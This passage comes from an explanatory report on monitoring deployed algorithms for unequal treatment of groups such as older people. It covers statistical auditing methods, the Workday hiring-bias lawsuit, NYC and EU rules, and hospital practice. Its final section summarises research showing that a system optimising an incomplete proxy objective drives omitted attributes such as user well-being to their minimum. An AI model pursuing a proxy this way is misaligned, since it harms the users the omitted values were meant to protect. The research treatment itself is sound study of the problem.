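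The index depends only on the values, not on which users have them. If a redesign cuts older users' visits from ten a month to two and raises those of an equal number of younger users from two to ten, the index does not change. LinkedIn's analysts looked for the affected groups only after the index had flagged an experiment, so they could miss a swap like this. The choice of metric also matters, since older people's extra visits will look like a benefit even if they return to a site because they could not finish a task.

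### Searching for badly served subgroups

Comparing groups works only if someone thinks of the right ones, and combinations of attributes are easy to miss, as fairness gerrymandering shows. An automated search can suggest groups to investigate by training a simple model, such as a decision tree, on users' features and records of whether the system served each user well. The model predicts poor service from those features, and the groups with the highest predicted rates can then be examined more closely. On a helpline, one such group might be women over 80 who call from landlines.

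Such a search also turns up groups that have merely been unlucky. Suppose a system treats everyone alike and an analyst tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level. About five will show a significant gap, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. There are several ways to correct for this:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the 100 tests must meet a 0.05% level. In the helpline example, this raises the number of callers needed from 3,800 to about 9,100 per group.
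- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues use, limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list × 5% ÷ the number of tests, and flags every group up to that point. This finds more real problems at the cost of a few false ones, which is a reasonable trade in a first screening.
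- The analyst can search for candidates in half of the data and test only those candidates on the other half. Fewer tests need correcting, but each small group loses half its members.

Judging whether each answer is good is often the most laborious part of testing a chatbot. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often test as few as 10 to 50 cases, and choose each one in light of earlier results. Their method automates this choice with an upper confidence bound, which selects the cases that could plausibly be the worst given the results so far. The auditor therefore tries both cases that already look bad and cases that nobody has tested much. Classical tests assume that the analyst fixed the sampling plan in advance, so this kind of search needs different statistics.

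### Checking continuously without extra false alarms

An operator who tests fresh data every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if the system treats both groups equally. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset at that level also raises the risk of a false alarm, and an operator who does so indefinitely is certain to get one eventually.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this by imagining a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. The data are a stream of decisions about two groups, a and b. The sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each new pair of decisions, one from each group. After each pair, the sceptic's wealth K changes as follows:

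new K = old K × [1 + λ(Ŷ_a − Ŷ_b)]

Ŷ_a and Ŷ_b are the two decisions, and λ sets the size and direction of the bet. An algorithm chooses λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only earlier results. If the system is fair, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check after every decision and raise the alarm if the wealth reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm however long the audit lasts.

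Suppose the helpline cuts off 30% of older callers and 10% of younger ones, and the sceptic always bets half their wealth on older callers doing worse. The sceptic's wealth grows by half when only the older caller in a pair is cut off, halves when only the younger one is, and otherwise stays the same. The gains occur in 27% of pairs and the losses in 7%, so the wealth typically reaches $20 after about 50 pairs. If the cut-off rates were 12% and 10%, it would take around 3,000 pairs even with the best choice of λ. Continuous checking can therefore catch a large gap early, but it still needs a lot of data to detect a small one.

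The researchers compared betting with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches of credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the repeated tests sometimes produced false alarms in more than half of runs. Halving the permitted error with each batch controlled false alarms much better, but the tests then usually took longer than betting to detect a real gap. Betting also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, so it is suitable for monitoring fairness drift.

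The method may miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes. In a large system it will also eventually detect trivial differences, so Chugg and colleagues provide a version that tests only for gaps above a chosen size. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies sequential testing to outside audits, in which the auditor can only send inputs to a model and observe its outputs. The aim is to reach a reliable verdict with as few queries as possible.

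Older monitoring methods, such as CUSUM, need more tuning. CUSUM adds up deviations from normal and signals a change when the total crosses a threshold. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, its false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated set of patients it monitored than on the disease. A threshold that works for one hospital's patients may therefore fail for another's.

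Betting also solves the statistical problem with adaptive searches, because the sceptic may pick a different subgroup for every bet. Suppose a chatbot should answer at least 90% of questions correctly for every sizeable group, and an auditor suspects that one group gets only 60%. In the simplest version of Zhou and colleagues' method, each wrong answer multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If the auditor is right, the sceptic's wealth typically passes $20 after about ten answers. In the researchers' experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 answers.

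Winning the bet is evidence that at least one group falls below the standard, but it does not show which group is worst served. Losing it is only weak evidence that the chatbot meets the standard for every group, unless the auditor's search method would eventually have found a problem if one existed.

### Evidence from complaints

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to log. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports are useful for discovering harm, but that people can act on them only once they are combined. For example, a caller whose helpline agent hung up cannot tell whether the hang-up was bad luck or part of a pattern.

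*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) describes a statistical test for whether any group is over-represented in a stream of complaints. The test requires the group of each person who complains and each group's share of all users. If people over 75 make 10% of calls but 20% of complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of two. The test checks sequentially whether this factor exceeds a threshold β for any group, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups.

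A group may be over-represented simply because its members complain more readily. The researchers therefore ask how many complaints each group makes per harmful event. If no group exceeds the average by more than a factor of b, then for any group the test flags:

rate of harm in the group ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β/b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. Complaints alone are not enough to calculate b, so someone has to estimate or assume it.

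The researchers tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups, set β to 2 and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm. When they replayed the reports in order, the betting version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. But the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, so the result shows only how quickly the test can find the affected group once someone suspects a particular harm. The database also included reports that manufacturers and health professionals had to file, whereas a helpline depends on its callers to complain.

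A harder test used mortgage applications from 2019 and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The data included no complaints, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about which rejected applicants would complain. With β = 1.2, the betting test flagged its first group after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on the assumption. The groups it flagged had suffered harm 1.65 to 1.70 times as often as average. With β = 1.8, it needed between 4,629 and 16,425 complaints.

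The method can miss harm entirely when the people affected don't report it. Suppose the helpline cuts off older callers at twice the average rate, but they are half as likely as other callers to complain. The two effects cancel out (2 × 0.5 = 1), so older people's share of complaints equals their share of calls and the test finds nothing. Older people who cannot get through a phone menu may also be unable to use the same menu to complain. An alarm is still valid when a group under-reports, because the formula requires only a limit on over-reporting, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence of equal treatment. An alarm also takes longer for small groups, because the test needs more reports to detect the same degree of over-representation.

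### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

An auditor who suspects that a model predicts the wrong thing can use the test that Amanda Coston, a statistician at Berkeley, proposes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Discriminant validity is a term from psychology. A questionnaire for depression has it with respect to anxiety if it measures depression and not anxiety. Coston's version checks whether a model's scores predict permissible outcomes, such as students' grades, better than an impermissible one, such as their race. It works as follows:

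1. The auditor chooses one or more permissible outcomes, each an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal, and an impermissible one.
2. For each outcome separately, the auditor fits a curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities, using data set aside for this purpose.
3. The auditor calculates how wrong these probabilities are for each person. One measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
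4. A statistical test checks whether the loss is higher for the impermissible outcome. With several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than chance would explain.

If the loss is significantly higher for the impermissible outcome, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

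Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-median first-year grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either. Without the separate curves in step 2, both models would have appeared to pass.

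The race result needs careful interpretation because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model with no information about race could give every student a 93% chance of being white and have an average log loss of only 0.25, while guessing a 50% chance of above-median grades gives a loss of 0.69. To pass, a model must predict race worse than it predicts every permissible outcome, so even this uninformative model would fail. Other evidence supports the finding for the ordinary model, which scored a random white student above a random non-white one 89% of the time, but a student with above-median first-year grades above one without them only 63% of the time. The scores from the model trained to hide race were only weakly correlated with race, so the lopsided data may explain much of its result. Comparing each loss with that of a constant guess would separate the effect of the lopsided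 data from that of a real link between the scores and race.

Coston also tested the COMPAS risk scores, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The scores did not pass for race or for being under 25. They narrowly missed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 where 0.025 was required. They were not close to passing for age, which adds to doubts about whether they measure much beyond youth. But fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, and this imbalance may again have contributed to the result.

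The test has further limits, most of which Coston acknowledges. It covers only the impermissible outcomes that an auditor thinks to name and has data on. A model can also pass while predicting a poor permissible outcome, and re-arrest is a doubtful measure of crime. The COMPAS data have the selective-labels problem because they leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

### When the operator has no group data

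Banks and hospitals usually know their customers' and patients' dates of birth, but a helpline or news site may not, and records of race are often missing. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* (2021), which draws on workshops and conversations with experts, gives several reasons for these gaps. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR restrict the collection of sensitive data, and many companies' policies allow staff to collect only data with a specified use. Legal teams also worry that the records could make the company liable by revealing discrimination it has no plan to fix. When companies do ask, people often give incomplete or unreliable answers. In the United States, lenders generally may not collect data on applicants' race, except for mortgages.

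Some auditors therefore infer the missing attribute. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Errors in inferred labels mix the groups together. Suppose a helpline fails 20% of older callers and 10% of younger ones, and the operator guesses callers' ages from their voices. If 300 of the 1,000 callers labelled "older" are really younger, the measured failure rate for that label is 17%. If 300 of the 9,000 labelled "younger" are really older, the rate for that label is 10.3%. The measured gap is then 6.7 percentage points instead of 10.

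Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how using inferred race affects a real audit. They took the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and assigned each the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. They then inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and area. The method labelled 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white, while 22% of the voters it labelled Black were white.

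The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than white drivers. The middle column shows the gap that mislabelling would leave if the errors were otherwise unrelated to premiums.

| Group | Stated race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Using inferred race exaggerates the premium gap for Black drivers by 29%. Random labelling errors would shrink every gap by mixing the groups, but these errors are not random. Both the inference method and premiums depend partly on where people live, so mislabelled people can pay different premiums from the rest of their group. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, inferred race still overstated the gap for Black drivers, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. An auditor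 with only inferred labels would not know whether the true gap was larger or smaller than the measured one.

The privacy objection applies to both collecting and inferring group data. Partnership on AI warns that such records can expose people to the discrimination an audit is meant to prevent. It also warns that companies may reuse the records for other purposes, or governments may demand them. Inferring race also forces people into a few official categories, which hides smaller groups within them.

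But without group data, people often discover discrimination only when individuals publicise their experiences, as customers did when Apple Card reportedly offered women lower credit limits. According to the sample-size calculation, an audit of the helpline needs only a few thousand older callers, so the operator could ask a random sample of callers for their age instead of asking everyone. A trusted third party could hold the answers and report only the comparison. Xin and colleagues also favour such intermediaries over unstructured reliance on inferred labels. However, the people who decline to answer may be those the system serves worst.

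### Matching methods to mechanisms

An operator can choose a method according to the kind of harm it suspects.

| Method | Mechanism it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disaggregated monitoring of the recorded outcome | An average that hides poor service to a known group | The group is too small, or the label is biased |
| Disaggregated comparison with a separate measure of the goal | Label bias, or a horizon that is too short | The measure is expensive, or takes years to collect |
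| A/B test, by group or with the Atkinson index | A new objective, such as clicks or speed, that helps some users at the expense of others | The metric does not reflect benefit, or groups swap places and leave the index unchanged |
| Automated subgroup search | An average that hides poor service to an unexpected group | Chance produces false alarms, or corrections hide small gaps |
| Sequential test | A gap that grows through a feedback loop or fairness drift | The gap is small or brief |
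| Complaint-based test | Behavioural data that record failures as successes | People who suffer harm do not complain |
| Discriminant validity test | A model that predicts group membership better than the intended goal | Nobody names the right impermissible outcome, or one outcome is much more common than another |
| Comparison of who sees an advert, using known or inferred groups | Prices or predicted clicks that skew delivery | Errors in the inferred groups shrink or exaggerate the gap |

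## Monitoring after deployment: legal duties and practice

Few laws require the operator of an AI system to check whether it treats age groups differently. In the United States, the main pressure to check is the risk of a lawsuit. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring software but does not require them to cover age. The European Union's monitoring duty for high-risk systems will have no practical effect before December 2027.

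### US law on unintended age discrimination

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) lets workers aged 40 and over sue for disparate impact, though an employer can defend itself by citing a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court confirmed this for employees in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). Employees who sue must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparate impact on a protected group, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

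Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring the same claim. The trade news site HR Dive (2026) notes that the federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits, which cover states including Illinois and Florida, have held that they cannot. The dispute is over a sentence in the Act that forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, argues that "any individual" must include applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. A federal court in northern California had already accepted this reading in a case against the accountancy firm PwC that settled for nearly $12 million in 2021. The question is crucial for screening software because nearly everyone it screens is an applicant.

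### The claims in Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put Workday's 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), which relays a Reuters report in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

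Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and employers had rejected him every time. One of these jobs closely matched contract work he was already doing for the hiring company. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

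The complaint alleges that a Workday tool learns from an employer's existing staff and favours applicants who resemble them. If so, resemblance to current employees is a proxy objective for ability to do the job. At a company with a young workforce, that proxy could disadvantage older applicants even if the tool had no record of their age. Mobley's CV gave 1995 as his graduation year, from which software could infer that he was over 40. Workday disputes the allegation about training and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" protected characteristics, but even if that is true, the tools could still have a disparate impact.

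Another tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match with a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The proxy objective is the skills the software can extract from a document. The tool might underrate someone who learned a skill under an older name, but that is only a hypothesis. No court has yet decided whether any Workday tool disadvantages older applicants.

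### Rulings from 2024 to 2026

Workday first argued that, as a software vendor, it fell outside the employment discrimination laws. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. At this stage a judge must assume the factual allegations are true, so the ruling established only that the case could proceed.

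Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about a harmful effect is not enough to prove intent. Disparate impact therefore became the central theory of the case.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective action. Workday had objected that employers can switch its AI features off, that the tools may work differently at each company, and that applicants vary in their qualifications. Lin answered that all the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. They did not need to show that they would have got the job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms.

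To belong to the collective, an applicant must meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. The three conditions make the collective much smaller, but someone has to identify the applicants who meet them. According to the consultancy Integral Recruiting, the court later added applicants processed by HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired.

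In March 2026 Lin ruled that the ADEA lets applicants sue for disparate impact, rejecting the view of the two appeals courts. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* plays down the ruling's importance, since California courts and the federal employment regulator had long taken the same position. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately, so the appeals court for the western states has yet to rule on the ADEA question in this case. In June Lin had also allowed claims under California law to proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

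### Bias tests that outsiders cannot see

Workday says that it tests its products thoroughly to check that they do not disadvantage protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs asked for the results, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold them. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the tests to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that the tests existed.

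For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing. The rule has some merit, since a company that had to give its opponents every unfavourable result might stop testing. But it also means that applicants cannot learn what the tests found from a company's statement about its testing.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. But she ordered Workday to hand over the demographic reports it files with the government about its own workforce and hiring, since it uses the same tools itself.

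These gaps became important in November. The plaintiffs had asked Lin in September 2026 to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, none of which the court has yet ruled on:

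- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, Workday contends, there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

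The second argument exposes a serious weakness in the case, because statistical evidence of an age disparity requires some record of age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used to infer age when identifying people to notify. The plaintiffs could analyse outcomes the same way, but they would need the applications, and inferring age would introduce errors.

The third argument is weaker than it looks. On the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, employers made about one offer for every 13 applications, so most people will report rejection or silence whether or not software screened them. Comparing rejection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the AI features, would be much more informative. For the same reason, Mobley's long run of rejections is only modest evidence of discrimination. If each application had an independent one-in-13 chance of success, about one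 in 3,000 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time, and people who apply for that many jobs probably have below-average chances.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case. It cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

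In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. That September the EEOC instructed its staff to close all their disparate impact investigations. Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver whose investigation was closed, sued to have it reopened. Maatman and colleagues report that a judge dismissed her case in November 2025 for lack of standing and suggested that she sue Amazon directly.

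The order did not change the ADEA, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. But unlike a rejected applicant, investigators can request an employer's records before anyone goes to court. The change may have had less effect on AI cases. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never sued an employer over its use of AI, even before the order.

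### Connecticut's rule on automated decisions

Some states have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's SB 5 took effect in part on 1 October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that employers there can no longer defend against a discrimination claim by citing their use of an automated tool. The law covers tools whose scores, rankings or recommendations are a substantial factor in an employment decision. From October 2027, employers must also disclose details such as a tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses.

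Mills calls the rule on defences the strictest of its kind in any state, but it may change little in court because Lin had already rejected the idea that companies could escape liability by handing hiring decisions to software. Another provision, which lets Connecticut's civil rights commission consider evidence of anti-bias testing, could do more to encourage monitoring, although testing does not guarantee protection. An employer that wanted credit for its tests would presumably have to show the results, which gives it a reason not to keep them privileged.

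### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires something closer to monitoring. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

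If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure can miss differences among the highest scores. If an employer interviews only the highest-scoring 5% of applicants, men and women may have unequal chances of an interview even when the same share of each scores above the median.

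The city requires these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. In this invented example, a tool selects 380 of 1,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 180 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Under 40 | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 40 and over | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.40 |

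The published audit would include the first two rows but not the last two. A reader would see a ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths benchmark, but would not learn that the tool selected older applicants at less than half the rate of younger ones. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

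Enforcement has also been poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit covering the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Mills reports that the city had misrouted complaints and reviewed employers' published audits superficially. The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it reviewed. When the state's auditors rechecked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible cases. The city agency responsible has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

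### The EU's post-market monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. They must follow a written plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, human oversight and examining data for bias. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits.

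Article 26 also requires an organisation that uses such a system, which the Act calls a deployer, to monitor it in operation and tell the provider about any risks it discovers. This division makes sense because an employer can see who gets hired, while the vendor can compare results across many employers. In Mobley's case, by contrast, the vendor and the employers have each said that the data should come from the other.

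The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators agreed in 2026 to delay them, after the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 has little practical force until then, because it applies only to high-risk systems. It also does not specify which groups a provider must compare or how large a gap is acceptable, so a provider could comply with a plan that barely covers age.

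### How many organisations check for bias

The best figures on practice come from American hospitals. In a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models or had high operating margins were more likely to do these checks. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore depend on models that nobody has tested on people like them.

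The federal health department's analysis of the 2024 survey found higher figures. Roughly four-fifths of hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy, and three-quarters said they evaluated it for bias. The trend is encouraging, but these figures are self-reported. A hospital could truthfully say it had checked for bias after comparing men and women once, without ever looking at patients over 80. A check can also miss the problem if it relies on a biased label, as with the insurance-cost algorithm.

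### Official guidance on monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organisations to plan for monitoring before deployment, and to let users give feedback, appeal decisions and have them overridden. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (March 2026) distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, ranging from checking whether a system still works as intended to studying its large-scale effects on people. Neither document sets a numerical limit for differences between groups, so operators have to choose their own.

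### What a working programme contains

An operator needs to watch for changes in who uses the system, in what its label or reward measures, and in how staff treat its output. Staff who treat a score as advice at launch may treat it as the decision once they are busy. The operator also needs to watch for model updates, since a vendor can change a model without telling the people who rely on it.

For the helpline from earlier, which cuts off calls at five minutes, a monitoring plan could be short.

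| Element | The helpline's plan |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service, whose bonus does not depend on call length |
| Measure | Whether a random sample of callers still have the same problem a week later |
| Groups | Under 65, and 65 and over, with people over 80 reported separately when there are enough of them |
| Thresholds | Investigate any statistically significant gap, and suspend the cut-off if the gap reaches ten percentage points |
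| Review dates | Every three months, and after every change to the software |
| Power to stop | The owner can send all calls to human agents without asking the software team |

Operators need to survey more people to detect smaller gaps between groups. If 10% of younger callers and 15% of older callers still have their problem after a week, the operator needs answers from about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A helpline that can survey only 100 older people a quarter should combine results from several quarters, or accept that it will detect only very large gaps.

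The thresholds need to be written down before the results arrive, because a manager who has just seen a nine-point gap can easily argue that the limit should be ten. The choice of groups to compare matters as much. The UK liver scheme had a monitoring committee from the start, but the measures used to compare revised versions of its score did not include age. In Amsterdam, by contrast, an official with the authority to end the welfare pilot did so.

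### Tools that staff cannot override

Staff who work with a system every day often notice bad results before they show up in the statistics, but some systems give staff no way to act on what they notice. Australia introduced a home-care programme for older people, Support at Home, in November 2025. An assessor visited the applicant and entered answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm then set the person's level of funding. At launch, assessors could not override the result, even if they thought the person needed more help. Applicants could ask for a review, but that put the burden on people who might be frail or unwell.

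There is a reasonable case for limiting discretion, because two assessors may judge the same person differently and a fixed formula prevents them from favouring people who argue well. But a ban on overrides removes a useful source of monitoring data. If assessors could record their disagreements and reasons, the department could count the disagreements by age, diagnosis and living situation. A cluster of disagreements about people with dementia who live alone, for instance, would suggest that the questions fail to capture what those people need. The department could collect this information even if the algorithm's decision stood until a second person reviewed it.

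## Revising the objective over time

When monitoring shows that a system is failing a group of users, the operator can keep the system and change what it optimises. In theory, one change will rarely be enough, because an objective that works well at first can do harm once a system has optimised it far enough.

### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J of them, where J < L, in a system's proxy objective. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the system can raise one only by lowering another. The true value of a state s is U(s), and the system can reach only states that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0.

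Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the attributes can total at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

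| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising a proxy makes users better off at first, but eventually leaves them worse off than when it began, even though the proxy rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. For example, if the proxy measures revenue and omits diversity, the system could trade any remaining diversity for more revenue, so it would not yet have settled.

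They also prove that, whichever attributes the proxy includes, true value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. A better optimisation algorithm does not help, because the fault is in the objective.

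### Changing the proxy during optimisation

The remedy in the model is to keep changing which attributes the system is rewarded for. The designer calculates each attribute's sensitivity, the value gained per unit of cost:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommender, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. Revenue and engagement quality start at 3 and have a sensitivity of 1/6, compared with 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designer is right to reward revenue and engagement quality at first. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and no trade between them adds value. If the system has already passed that point, the designer should reward diversity and well-being instead.

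Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true value rises at every step if the designer always rewards the most sensitive attributes, the system wastes no resources, and it changes the world only slightly between reviews. If the system can also hold the omitted attributes constant, rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes at each step leads to the best possible state. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Because the world must change only slightly between reviews, an operator who optimises faster must also review the objective more often.

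In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth doubts that designers can follow this procedure, because it requires them to measure every attribute and its effect on true value. People use proxies because they cannot do that. Neth suggests a more modest rule, "chill optimization", in which designers pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better one. They then need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because effects may be delayed or something else may have caused the change.

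### When maximising a proxy does harm

Neth also objects to the compactness condition, which rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. The theorem on falling value applies only if omitted attributes can fall far enough. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone produces 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Someone who began with three units of each drops from a total of 6 to 4.25. Someone who began with two of each gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25, although the best possible total is 6.64.

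Neth therefore proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance holds if, in every best achievable state, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best state.
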